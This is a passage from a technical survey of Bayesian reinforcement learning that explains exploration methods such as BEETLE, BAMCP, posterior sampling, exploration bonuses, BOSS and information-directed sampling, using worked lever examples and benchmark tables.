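Suppose an agent has two pulls and doesn't discount. A safe lever pays 0.5, and an unknown lever pays 1 with probability $\theta$ and otherwise nothing. One plan is to pull the unknown lever, then pull it again if it pays and switch to the safe lever if it doesn't. Its expected reward is $\theta + \theta^2 + 0.5(1-\theta) = 0.5 + 0.5\theta + \theta^2$. Pulling the safe lever twice earns 1. The expected reward of any fixed plan is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities, because the probability of each sequence of results is a product of them.

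To value a plan, the agent averages the plan's polynomial over its belief. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely, the first plan is worth 1.08 and the second 1, so the agent should try the unknown lever. If the agent has already seen the lever fail once, the first plan is worth only 0.83. The optimal value at each belief is therefore the highest of a set of averaged polynomials, and which polynomial gives that value depends on the belief.

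Poupart and colleagues prove that this holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Each further step of planning multiplies the number of terms by up to the number of states, so the polynomials soon become unwieldy. Their algorithm, BEETLE, approximates each new polynomial with a combination of 200 fixed functions, and improves the plan only at 2,000 sampled beliefs that an agent might reach. This happens offline, so when the agent acts, it only has to update its counts and look up the best action, which took less than 0.3 seconds.

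BEETLE was tested on the chain from the 1998 experiments and on a system that gives spoken prompts to help people with cognitive disabilities wash their hands. The system has to learn how each user responds. The table shows the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs. The simple alternative solves the average model before every action and ignores the value of learning.

| Problem | Unknown parameters | Best possible with the model known | Average model | BEETLE |
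|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one slip probability for both actions | 1 | 3677 | 3642 | 3650 |
| Chain, one slip probability per action | 2 | 3677 | 3257 | 3648 |
| Chain, all transitions unknown | 40 | 3677 | 3078 | 1754 |
| Handwashing, same user habits for both actions | 4 | 1153 | 1133 | 1146 |
| Handwashing, separate habits per action | 8 | 1153 | 991 | 1082 |
| Handwashing, all transitions unknown | 270 | 1083 | 297 | 385 |

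In the chain with one shared slip probability, every action gives the agent the same information, so ignoring the value of learning doesn't lower its score. Planning for information clearly helps when each action has its own slip probability, because the agent has to try both. BEETLE then comes within 30 points of the best possible score, while the average-model agent falls 420 points short.

The benefit disappeared when all 40 parameters of the chain were unknown. BEETLE earned a total reward of 1,754, close to the 1,697 that model-free VPI earned in its first 1,000 steps and the roughly 1,600 from always taking the short-sighted action. Poupart and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of preparing a good policy for so many possible models.

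A more accurate prior usually helped. Adding 10 imaginary observations per state and action, in the true proportions, raised BEETLE's score on the full chain to 3,453. With 30 the score reached 3,656, but with 20 it was only 2,034. A more accurate prior shouldn't make a good planner that much worse, so the drop probably comes from BEETLE's approximations.

### Looking ahead from the current belief

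An agent can avoid preparing for every belief by planning only from the one it has now. The simplest way is to build a tree of possible futures, which branches into actions at each decision and into results after each action. The agent estimates the values at the bottom, then works back up, averaging over results and taking the maximum over actions.

A full tree is too large, but the agent can sample a few results for each action instead of listing them all. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed that this method, sparse sampling, can come close to the optimal action with a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states, though it still grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. With two actions and five sampled results per action, for example, each step multiplies the tree by ten.

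Wang and colleagues adapted sparse sampling to hyper-states and used the belief to decide where to grow the tree. Their algorithm repeatedly walks down the tree from the root. At each decision, it draws a model from the belief at that point and follows the action that is best in that model. If the tree has no branch for that action, the algorithm adds one and returns to the root. At each result, it either samples a new result and adds it to the tree or follows an existing branch. The tree therefore grows more under promising actions than under poor ones.

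The random draw determines only where the search looks. The agent chooses its action by working back up the finished tree, and this calculation includes actions the search never visited. At the bottom of the tree, the algorithm assumes the agent will stop learning and repeat the action with the highest mean reward until the end.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with VPI and several other rules on four bandit problems with horizons of up to 20 pulls, and averaged the results over 1,000 to 10,000 repetitions. Two problems had five separate arms. In the other two, the agent chose from a continuous range of actions, and similar actions had similar rewards.

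With five arms, methods that looked ahead earned more than the myopic rules, including VPI given a comparable amount of computation. The Bayesian version did hardly better than plain sparse sampling, which suggests that looking ahead mattered more than choosing which branches to search. In the continuous problems, the Bayesian version clearly beat both plain sparse sampling and the myopic rules. Those results are less fair to VPI, which can't handle a continuous range of actions and had to choose from a random sample of them.

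None of the four problems has states to move between, so they leave out much of what makes planning hard. In a full MDP, every random draw inside the tree would require solving a whole model. Every new branch also requires applying Bayes' rule again, which is fast for counts but slow for more complex beliefs.

### Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning

Guez, Silver and Dayan, in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), removed both costs. Their algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), runs thousands of simulated futures before each real action and keeps the results in a tree. Each simulation works as follows:

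1. Draw one model from the agent's current belief and use it for the whole simulation.
2. Starting at the root, choose the action with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$
where $h$ is the history so far, $Q$ is the average return from earlier simulations, and $N$ counts visits. The second term gives neglected branches another chance.
3. Let the drawn model produce the next state, and repeat step 2 until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree.
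4. Add that history to the tree, then continue with a simple default policy, called a rollout, until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
5. Update the averages for every action taken in the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

Step 1 is called root sampling. With it, the algorithm doesn't have to update its belief at every branch, even though the simulated agent learns as it goes. In the lever example with the test that is right 80% of the time, about 300 of 1,000 simulations use model A and 700 use model B. The test comes out "A" in about 240 of the first group and 140 of the second. So 63% of the simulations that reach the "A" branch use model A, which matches the posterior that Bayes' rule gave earlier. The supplement to *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* proves by induction that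 root sampling works at every branch.

The proof requires that the choice of action in the tree depend only on the simulated history, not on which model was drawn. This condition distinguishes BAMCP from the sampling methods behind VPI, which solve each sampled model separately, as if the agent knew which one it was in. In BAMCP, the simulated agent has to learn this by pulling arms, and any reward it loses on those pulls lowers its simulated return.

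BAMCP draws each row of the model's probabilities only when a simulation first uses it. The maze has 264 states and four actions, so a whole model has 1,056 rows, and one simulation uses only some of them. Guez and colleagues report that this lazy sampling made the algorithm 35 times faster in the maze.

Rollouts matter most when there is little time to plan. Random moves would rarely reach a distant goal, so the agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its real experience in the background. During a rollout, it follows the resulting policy half the time and moves at random the other half. This steers simulations towards places where it has already found reward.

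As the number of simulations $N$ grows, BAMCP's value estimate converges to the Bayes-optimal value, apart from a small error from cutting simulations short, and its bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log N / N$. But there is no guarantee of accuracy for any particular number of simulations. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that their search rule can favor worse plans for a long time if the best plan starts with a stretch of low rewards, as exploratory plans often do.

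BAMCP was tested for convergence on bandits, where Gittins indices give the right answer. In one case, a safe arm paid 0.5 and the belief about a risky arm was equivalent to 17 successes and 19 failures. The risky arm's mean was only 0.47, but its Gittins index was 0.5044, above the safe arm's 0.5, so trying it was correct. BAMCP converged slowly in such cases, but choosing the wrong arm would have lost little expected reward, since the two choices were worth 10.088 and 10.084.

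### What BAMCP achieved

Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on the loop and the larger maze from 1998 and on two slippery grids, each with a single rewarding square. BAMCP could plan for up to 0.25 seconds per step in the loop, 1 second in the grids and 1.5 seconds in the maze. The table gives total reward.

| Method | Loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
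| SBOSS (merges several sampled models optimistically) | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BFS3 (tree search with upper and lower bounds) | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| BEB (bonus based on visit counts) | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 184.6 |
| Bayesian Q-learning with VPI, from earlier work | 326 | – | – | 817.6 |
| IEQL+, from earlier work | 264 | – | – | 269.4 |

BAMCP came first in every environment, though the count bonus was less than two points behind in the loop. The gaps were wider in the larger environments. Guez and colleagues tuned the rival methods they ran for each task and reported the best setting, while BAMCP used the same search constant throughout. The count bonus performed best with a different setting in each environment.

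In the maze, BFS3's use of upper bounds hurt its performance. Every reward is zero until the agent finishes a long route, so unexplored branches keep their optimistic bounds even after one simulation has solved the maze. BAMCP uses averages, so a single successful simulation immediately draws the search towards the route it found.

BAMCP's lead of 148 points over VPI in the maze doesn't show how much of the gain comes from planning through future beliefs. Guez and colleagues copied VPI's scores from Strens, who gave no planning times, and those scores belong to the model-free version from 1998. BAMCP had an environment model, a sparse prior that suits mazes, and over a second of computation per step on later hardware. Strens's results suggest that a model alone can make a large difference. The natural comparison is the 1999 method, which combines VPI with a belief over models, but the table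 has no entry for it.

Strens's own model-based learners had scored higher than BAMCP in the maze, but they had some advance knowledge of its layout, and Guez and colleagues left out such results.

Another test used an infinite grid. Each row and column has a hidden quality between 0 and 1, and the chance that a square contains a reward is the product of its row's quality and its column's quality. A reward disappears once the agent collects it, but finding one raises the estimated chance of rewards in the rest of that row and column. A belief that treats the rows of the transition matrix as independent cannot represent this connection. The posterior has no simple formula, so BAMCP approximates it with a slower random-sampling method. With root sampling, it needs these samples only for the current belief, and with lazy sampling, it can ignore the infinitely many squares that a simulation never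 visits.

Over 200 steps in 50 such grids, BAMCP collected more reward when it had more time to plan. It also did better with the correct prior than with one that swapped the typical qualities of rows and columns. The only other comparison was with random movement, so this experiment shows that BAMCP can plan in an infinite environment, but not how it compares there with simpler rules. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) later described BAMCP's performance on a range of benchmarks as near the state of the art.

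### Networks that learn how to explore

BAMCP needs an explicit belief and plans again at every step. Another approach, a form of meta-learning, does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network in many environments until it has learned a general strategy for exploring new ones.

Suppose a network is trained on many two-lever machines, 30% of which follow model A. The network remembers its past actions and rewards, and training adjusts it to maximize total discounted reward on each machine. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest average it can achieve is 62.2, and it can do so only by trying the unknown lever once and then staying with the better one. The mix of training machines acts as the prior and the network's memory takes over the role of the belief, so nobody has to write down a belief or apply Bayes' rule.

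The prior still affects the policy. If only 5% of the training machines followed model A, the best policy would be never to try the unknown lever, because 5% is below the threshold of 7.4%. The network would then never try that lever on any machine, including those where it pays 10.

RL², from 2016, was the first major work of this kind. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of its past from one step to the next. The network keeps this summary across episodes and loses it only when the environment changes, so it can explore in the first episode and use what it learned in later ones.

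A later method, variBAD, gives the memory more structure. One network reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the environment. The policy receives this distribution and the current state, much as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that variBAD needs less data than methods that retrain the network's weights for each new task.

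Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace this line of work up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a much larger system that adapts quickly to unfamiliar tasks. Its training also relied on an automatic curriculum, which selects suitable tasks as the agent improves, and on distillation, in which one network learns from another. They add that large general-purpose models increasingly show similar abilities without training designed to produce them, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has really learned how to learn.

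Training still takes a lot of resources. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to make it more efficient by bringing planning back into it. Like variBAD, the method learns an approximate belief. During training, it also simulates a set of possible futures from that belief, drops the less promising ones and copies the better ones. This planning produces better choices than the network would make on its own, and the network then learns to imitate them. With exact computation, repeating the planning and imitation would converge to the Bayes-optimal policy.

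They tested the method on a single graphics processor, using two tasks in which the agent had to find the best value of an unknown function or find rewards in a grid. Training needed less experience and running time as the planner's budget grew, and the method was more efficient than RL². These tasks are far smaller than the Adaptive Agent's, so it is unclear whether planning reduces them as much at that scale.

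*Beyond Markovian* (2025) uses the same idea to explain why a language model that reasons in text should ever go back and reconsider a step. In a fully known problem with discounted reward, the best policy never does this, because making an error and correcting it takes more text than being right the first time. A model that is unsure which problem it faces can gain from trying an approach and changing it if it fails. Similarly, in the lever example, only an agent that doesn't know the environment model has reason to pull a lever that may turn out to be worse. This explains why backtracking can be rational, but it doesn't show that Bayes-adaptive training is the best way to produce it.

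### Planning for tasks with several stages

So far, reward has depended only on the current state and action. Many real instructions, such as "collect the key, then open the door, and never enter the kitchen," also depend on the past. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such instructions, with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extends BAMCP to these tasks. The method first translates the instruction into an automaton, whose states record how far the task has progressed. The planner then tracks the environment's state, the agent's belief and the automaton's state together. If a simulation enters a part of the automaton from which success is impossible, the planner stops the simulation and gives it a value of zero.

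For grids, the belief consists of Dirichlet counts. For a simulated cart balancing a pole, whose state is continuous, it is a set of neural networks, each with a probability. After every real step, the agent multiplies each probability by how likely the result was under that network. This weighting follows Bayes' rule, unlike the one in PhyB, which depended on predicted reward.

Hau and Abate compared the planner with a model-free learner that uses the same kind of automaton. The first four tasks below take place on a slippery 10 × 10 grid.

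| Task | Planner's result | Model-free result | Planner's training episodes | Model-free training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 | 200 |
| Reach two goals in order and avoid a danger zone | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 | 125 |
| Reach three goals in order | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 | 125 |
| Keep returning to two goals | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 | 400 |
| Balance the pole and avoid a danger zone | 200 steps | 200 steps | 180 | 250 |
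| The same, while returning to a set position | 100% | 100% | 160 | 220 |

Both methods eventually learn most of the tasks, so their final results are close. The planner learns with 25% to 40% fewer episodes in every task but the first.

With the same amount of training, tracking the automaton's state in the tree raised the completion rate on the three-goal task from 7.8% with standard BAMCP to 99.8%. Without that state, the planner can't distinguish an agent that has reached two of the goals from one that has reached none.

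The planner also depended on small extra rewards for each stage completed. Without them, it succeeded in 5.7% of attempts after 75 episodes on the three-goal task and took 175 episodes to converge, compared with 125 for the model-free learner. Looking ahead through future beliefs doesn't help much if almost none of the simulated futures contain a reward. The table therefore isolates the effect of Bayesian planning only if the model-free learner had the same extra rewards.

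Hau and Abate also used the learned model to make training safer. If the planner's preferred action was too likely to lead straight into the danger zone, the agent took its second choice. Over 40 training episodes, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7. The standard deviations were about 2.6, so the improvement is modest. Checking only one step ahead can't protect an agent that has already reached a state with no safe way out.

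## Cheaper rules for exploring

BAMCP simulates thousands of futures before every real action. Several rules need less computation because they use the same kind of belief without working out how it might change later. Depending on the rule, the agent acts on a randomly drawn model, adds a bonus for poorly known actions, or weighs the reward an action gives up against the information it provides.

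A problem with three levers shows how these rules differ. Lever A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2, and lever B has these probabilities swapped. Lever C always gives a reward of 3 and switches on a light, which is red in model 1 and green in model 2. The agent starts by assigning each model probability 0.5.

An agent that knows the model earns 6 per pull on average. At a discount factor of 0.9, pulling C first is therefore worth $3 + 0.9 \times 60 = 57$, and no other plan is worth more. An agent that pulls only A and B can expect at most about 53.8, because each pull gives only weak evidence about the model. For instance, a payment from A raises the probability of model 1 only from 0.5 to 0.6.

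C is not the best lever in either model, so the only reason to pull it is for the information. But its VPI is zero, because its Q-value is known to be 57 in both models, while A and B each score 59.5.

### Posterior sampling

William Thompson proposed posterior sampling for choosing between two treatments in 1933, and Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000. The agent

1. draws one model from its belief,
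2. solves that model as if it were the true one,
3. follows the resulting policy for a while, and
4. updates its belief with what it has seen and draws again.

As the belief narrows, the sampled models grow closer to the true environment, and exploration fades without a schedule or bonus to tune. Each sample requires solving one MDP, whereas VPI needs 20 or 50 models. Strens reduces the computation further by starting each solution from the values of the best-guess model.

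Step 3 can make exploration much faster. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, and the agent starts ten steps from both. If it draws a new model before every step, it turns back half the time and needs 100 steps on average to reach an end, compared with ten if it keeps its first model.

Strens drew a new model whenever the agent returned to the start, and in the maze also every 24 steps. In the first 1,000 steps, posterior sampling earned 3,158 on the chain, against 2,855 for his learner with a single best-guess model, and 377 against 314 on the loop. In the maze, it earned 750 against 1,508 in the first 20,000 steps, but by the eighth phase of 20,000 steps it was slightly ahead, with 1,864 against 1,856. Posterior sampling probably started slowly there because the maze has many squares, and an early draw is likely to be wrong about many of them at once.

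Posterior sampling never pulls lever C, because C isn't optimal in any model it could draw. If it draws a new model before every pull, its expected reward in the example is about 52.4. This is lower than the 53.8 from always pulling whichever of A and B is more likely to be optimal. Both levers are equally informative, so the agent gains nothing by trying the less likely one.

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe the same problem in a robot that has to deliver a package in an unfamiliar building. Under posterior sampling, the robot tries one office after another and never stops at the lobby directory, because no optimal route to a known office includes that stop.

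Posterior sampling is a good default when no such directory exists, provided the agent can solve one model at a time and will act long enough to make up for its early losses.

### What regret bounds promise

Researchers usually judge these rules by regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for the true environment. Over $T$ steps it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^* - r_t\right),$$

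where $r_t^*$ is the reward under the best policy and $r_t$ is the agent's own. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step goes to zero.

*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* proves such a bound for an agent that is never reset to a starting state. At each step, the agent replaces its model with probability $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps a model for ten steps on average. With a suitable discount factor, its expected regret over $T$ steps is at most of the order of $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\tau$ is roughly how long a policy must run before its rewards reflect its long-run average. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles this bound, and so halves the bound on the average loss per step. The expectation is over the prior, so the bound applies to regret averaged over environments, weighted by how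 likely the agent initially thought each one.

Bayes-optimality implies nothing similar when rewards are discounted. In the earlier example with two levers, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent gives model A a probability of 0.05, that probability is below the threshold for exploring. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore always pulls the safe lever, and if model A is true, it forgoes 5 per step forever. Posterior sampling takes 20 draws on average to try the other lever, and then always pulls the better one. But under the agent's prior, its expected discounted reward is lower, at 49.55 compared with 50 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

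The conflict comes from discounting. An agent that maximizes expected total reward over $T$ undiscounted steps also minimizes expected regret, by definition, but computing that policy is as hard as any other exact planning problem.

Sample complexity instead counts the steps on which the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than some tolerance $\epsilon$. A policy that falls short by 0.01 on each of a million steps accumulates a large loss but adds nothing to the count at $\epsilon = 0.1$. A learner is called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") if, in any MDP, this count is very likely to stay below a polynomial in the size of the problem. The guarantee doesn't limit when the bad steps happen, so some may come late.

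### Bonuses on the average model

An agent can also plan in a single average model and add an exploration bonus to the reward of actions it knows little about. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a bonus based on counts:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{1 + n(s,a)} + \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V(s').$$

Here $\bar P$ contains the average transition probabilities under the belief, $n(s,a)$ is the total of the Dirichlet counts for that state and action (including the imaginary ones), and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The belief stays fixed during planning, so the agent solves one ordinary MDP without sampling.

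The bonus stands in for the value of future learning. One more observation changes a row of average probabilities by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total, so the possible gain from updating the belief shrinks at the same rate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent plans $H$ steps ahead. Kolter and Ng prove that the bonus is then at least as large as that gain when $\beta = 2H^2$. With this bonus, the agent is very likely to be within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about $|S||A|H^6/\epsilon^2$ steps, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

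The bound is far too loose to use for choosing $\beta$. For the five-state chain with $H = 6$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows about 47 million poor steps. The theorem requires $\beta = 72$, but the best value in the experiments was 2.5.

A rule that is close to Bayes-optimal also shares the failures of the Bayes-optimal policy. Kolter and Ng show this with two levers, one that pays 1 with probability 0.75 and another with a known payment that is slightly lower. After 100 pulls, the first lever's average payment is typically off from 0.75 by about 0.04, while a bonus of $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of pulls, has fallen to about 0.01. Bad luck can therefore push the better lever's average plus bonus below the known payment, and the agent then never pulls it again. They prove that any bonus that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ has this problem and so cannot be PAC-MDP. An older method,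 MBIE-EB, uses $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ and is PAC-MDP, but it explores much more.

The $1/n$ bonus is therefore better when early reward matters and the prior can be trusted, while the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus suits an agent that must eventually find the best policy.

Neither bonus depends on what an action would reveal. If the agent in the three-lever example counts its pulls of each lever separately and uses a bonus of $5/(1+n)$, it pulls A and B once each and then C, because C is the only lever it hasn't tried. It would do the same if C had no light.

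Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, replace the counts with the spread of the belief. Their bonus is

$$\beta_R\, \sigma_R(s,a) + \beta_P \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s'} \sigma_P^2(s' \mid s,a)},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the action's mean reward across candidate models and $\sigma_P$ is that of each transition probability. With independent Dirichlet rows, this falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, much like MBIE-EB. The advantage appears when rows are related. If all moves in a maze share one slip probability, a few moves anywhere reduce the bonus everywhere, and the agent doesn't have to test each square. If the agent knows that its environment is deterministic, one try of an action removes that action's bonus completely.

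Kolter and Ng compare their agent with the Bayes-optimal policy, but Sorg and colleagues bound the number of steps on which theirs does poorly compared with the best policy for the true environment. Their bound depends on how many observations are needed under the prior before the bonuses become small, so an informative prior gives a better guarantee.

A variance bonus can lead the agent to lever C if the agent treats the light as part of the next state, because the light's colour is then an unknown transition. But a light unrelated to A and B would produce the same bonus. If C instead identified the model through a reward of 3.00 or 3.01, its bonus would be almost zero.

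### Merging sampled models

BOSS, which John Asmuth and colleagues published in 2009, combines sampling with optimism. It draws $K$ models from the belief and merges them into one. In each state of the merged model, the agent chooses both an action and which of the $K$ models determines its result. With five samples and four actions, this gives 20 choices per state. Solving the merged model gives the return the agent could expect if every action had its most favourable effect among the samples.

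With enough samples, the merged model is very likely to be at least as good as the true one. This is the basis for a sample-complexity guarantee that depends on the prior. Optimism also makes the agent slow to give up on alternatives. In the lever example, once the agent is 90% sure of model 1, five samples still include model 2 about 41% of the time, and B then looks as good as A. C never looks best, because in every sample its reward is 3 and some other lever's average reward is 6.

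Sorg and colleagues compared the bonuses with published BOSS scores on the chain. The table gives total reward over 1,000 steps; the best possible total is about 3,677.

| Method | One slip probability for both actions | One slip probability per action | All transitions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, no bonus | 3642 | 3257 | 3078 |
| Bonus of $\beta/n$ | 3645 | 3642 | 3430 |
| Bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ | 3645 | 3642 | 3462 |
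| Variance bonus | 3645 | 3637 | 3465 |
| BOSS | 3657 | 3651 | 3003 |

Any of the bonuses recovers most of the performance lost by planning with the average model, and the choice of bonus makes little difference here. BOSS does slightly better when the prior leaves only one or two parameters to learn. With all 40 parameters unknown, it does worse than using no bonus, presumably because a merged model with so many uncertain rows is far too optimistic. BOSS therefore makes most sense when the prior is informative and the agent can tolerate pursuing possibilities that turn out to be false.

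### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, designed a rule for problems like the one with lever C, where one action provides information about others. It uses two numbers for each action. The first, $\Delta(a)$, is the expected regret from taking the action now. The second, $g(a)$, is its expected information gain about which action is best. The agent chooses the probabilities $\pi(a)$ of taking each action that minimize

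$$\frac{\left(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\right)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\, g(a)},$$

the squared regret per unit of information.

In the example, the best lever pays 6 on average, so $\Delta$ is 1 for A and B and 3 for C. Pulling C settles which lever is best and gains one bit, while pulling A gains only 0.029 bits. The ratio is therefore $3^2/1 = 9$ for C and $1^2/0.029 \approx 34$ for A. (With natural logarithms, which the paper uses, they are 13 and 50.)

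A mixture of actions can do better than any single action, and Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to mix more than two actions. Here the best mixture pulls C with probability 0.44 and A or B otherwise, which gives a ratio of about 7.7.

| Rule | First pull | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | C | 57 |
| Information-directed sampling | C with probability 0.44, otherwise A or B | 56.2 |
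| VPI | A or B | 53.8 |
| Posterior sampling, new model before every pull | A or B | 52.4 |

The advantage grows with the number of alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, one of $K$ levers gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, while an extra lever gives a small reward whose size identifies the good lever. Posterior sampling never pulls the extra lever and tries the others one by one, taking about 50 pulls on average when $K$ is 100. Information-directed sampling identifies the good lever by pulling the extra one once.

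The rule counts only information about which action is best, so an agent following it doesn't explore to learn irrelevant details. In another example, a shop can display as many products as it likes and each customer picks a favourite, so displaying everything is always optimal. An agent that sought information about the customer's tastes in general would hide the favourite to discover the second choice, leaving the customer with a less preferred product.

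The knowledge gradient values lever C more directly, by calculating how much one real observation would improve the next decision and multiplying this by the time remaining. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is 9. Pulling C raises the expected payment of the next choice from 5 to 6, so its score is $3 + 9 \times 1 = 12$. Pulling A raises it to 5.2, so its score is $5 + 9 \times 0.2 = 6.8$. The agent pulls C first and earns the full 57.

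But the knowledge gradient fails when it takes more than one observation to change the agent's choice. Suppose one lever pays 1 with probability 0.5. Another pays 1 with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, and the agent thinks the chance that it's 0.75 is 0.2. One success raises that chance to 0.43, which isn't enough to make the agent switch. The knowledge gradient for the pull is therefore zero, and the agent never tries the lever, however long it has. In this problem, information-directed sampling always gives the uncertain lever some probability of being pulled, because it counts evidence even when the evidence doesn't change the next choice.

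Russo and Van Roy prove that expected regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\Psi\, H(A^*)\, T},$$

where $\bar\Psi$ is the average ratio that the rule achieves and $H(A^*)$ is the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best. If rewards span a range of 1, the ratio is never above half the number of actions, and it is much lower when actions inform about each other. The rule's ratio at each step is no higher than posterior sampling's, so the same bounds apply to it.

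The rule isn't designed for discounting. At $\gamma = 0.3$, pulling C first is worth 5.57 and ignoring it at least 7.14, but the mixture still pulls C 44% of the time. The stakes do affect how often the agent pulls C. If A and B paid 10 with probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, it would pull C only about 2.5% of the time.

Most of the computation goes into $g(a)$. There is no general efficient method for computing it, because it requires averaging over the belief for every action and possible result. MDPs are harder still, because the agent may have to take several uninformative steps before it reaches the informative one. Liu and colleagues note that computational work has been limited to bandits and fairly small MDPs. The rule is worth the extra computation when some actions are known to be poor but reveal a lot.

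### Discounting reward estimates that are uncertain

A bonus is added to an estimated reward that may itself be wrong. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, reduce the influence of such estimates. If $\bar r$ is the mean reward and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the agent's uncertainty about a state and action, the agent plans in the average model with the reward

$$(1 - P_U)\,\bar r + P_U\,\mathcal{E}, \qquad P_U = \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}.$$

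If the maximum uncertainty is 10, an action with an uncertainty of 8 and a mean reward of 5 scores $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 8 = 7.4$. If one unlucky observation had lowered the mean from 9 to 5, this score would have dropped by only 0.8, while a score that adds a bonus to the mean would have dropped by 4. As the uncertainty goes to zero, the score approaches the mean reward.

The computation is the same as for a bonus, but the guarantee is stronger. Ma and Lee prove that regret is at most of the order of

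$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

apart from logarithms. No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than logarithmic factors, and it dominates after about $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$ steps. They prove a similar result for sample complexity, the first of its kind for a learner in a discounted MDP that has to travel to the states it wants to test. The results describe very long runs. For a maze with 56 states and four actions at $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term takes over after about seven million steps. They also require a prior that the data can outweigh.

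On the chain, EUBRL averaged 3,473 over 500 runs, with a standard error of 16. Its lead of 8 points over the variance bonus is well within the error. Several of the other scores are identical to those in older papers, including 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,003 for BOSS, so the comparison probably reuses their results. On the loop, EUBRL scored 395 out of a possible 400. RMAX, which gives every unknown action the highest possible reward, scored 394, the count bonus 386, and the average model without a bonus 233.

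The differences between methods were clearer on harder tasks. DeepSea is a square grid with the main reward in the far corner and a small penalty for every move to the right. Ma and Lee ran 20 random seeds for each grid size. Most methods solved the deterministic version, but posterior sampling did poorly as the grid grew, which they attribute to drawing new models too often. In a version with random rewards and transitions, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run.

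They also designed LazyChain, where the agent starts in the middle of a row of states. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and doing nothing carries none. With ten steps to either end, the left end gives a reward of 9, which only just offsets the penalties for getting there, and the right end gives 19. EUBRL solved this more reliably than the other methods and in fewer steps, even with a lot of noise in the transitions. Sharing a single Dirichlet belief across all states improved its results further. Measuring uncertainty by information gain instead of variance also raised the success rate, but took slightly more steps.

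For small problems like the chain, a simple bonus does about as well as EUBRL, which looks like the better choice when rewards are rare and far away.

### Exploring to get an accurate model

Sometimes an agent explores before anyone has decided what it should do. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) addresses this case by trying to minimize the largest error in any row of transition probabilities, without using rewards from the environment.

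With Dirichlet counts, the expected squared error of a row is the sum of its variances:

$$V(s,a) = \frac{1 - \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)^2}{n(s,a) + 1}.$$

For the robot with counts of 7, 3 and 1, the variance $V$ is $0.512/12 = 0.043$. The numerator is small for an action that nearly always has the same result, so that action needs few trials. The agent uses $V^\kappa$ as its reward and plans in the average model, giving every state and action a minimum share of planned visits. Raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 2 turns a threefold difference in variance into a ninefold difference in reward, so the agent concentrates more on the rows with the highest variance.

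An earlier version, also by Gu and colleagues, had to search over all plausible transition models while planning. The Bayesian version solves one average model per episode and converges at the same rate. After enough steps, the largest variance is close to what an agent that knew the best way to divide its visits could achieve, within a factor that approaches one as $\kappa$ grows.

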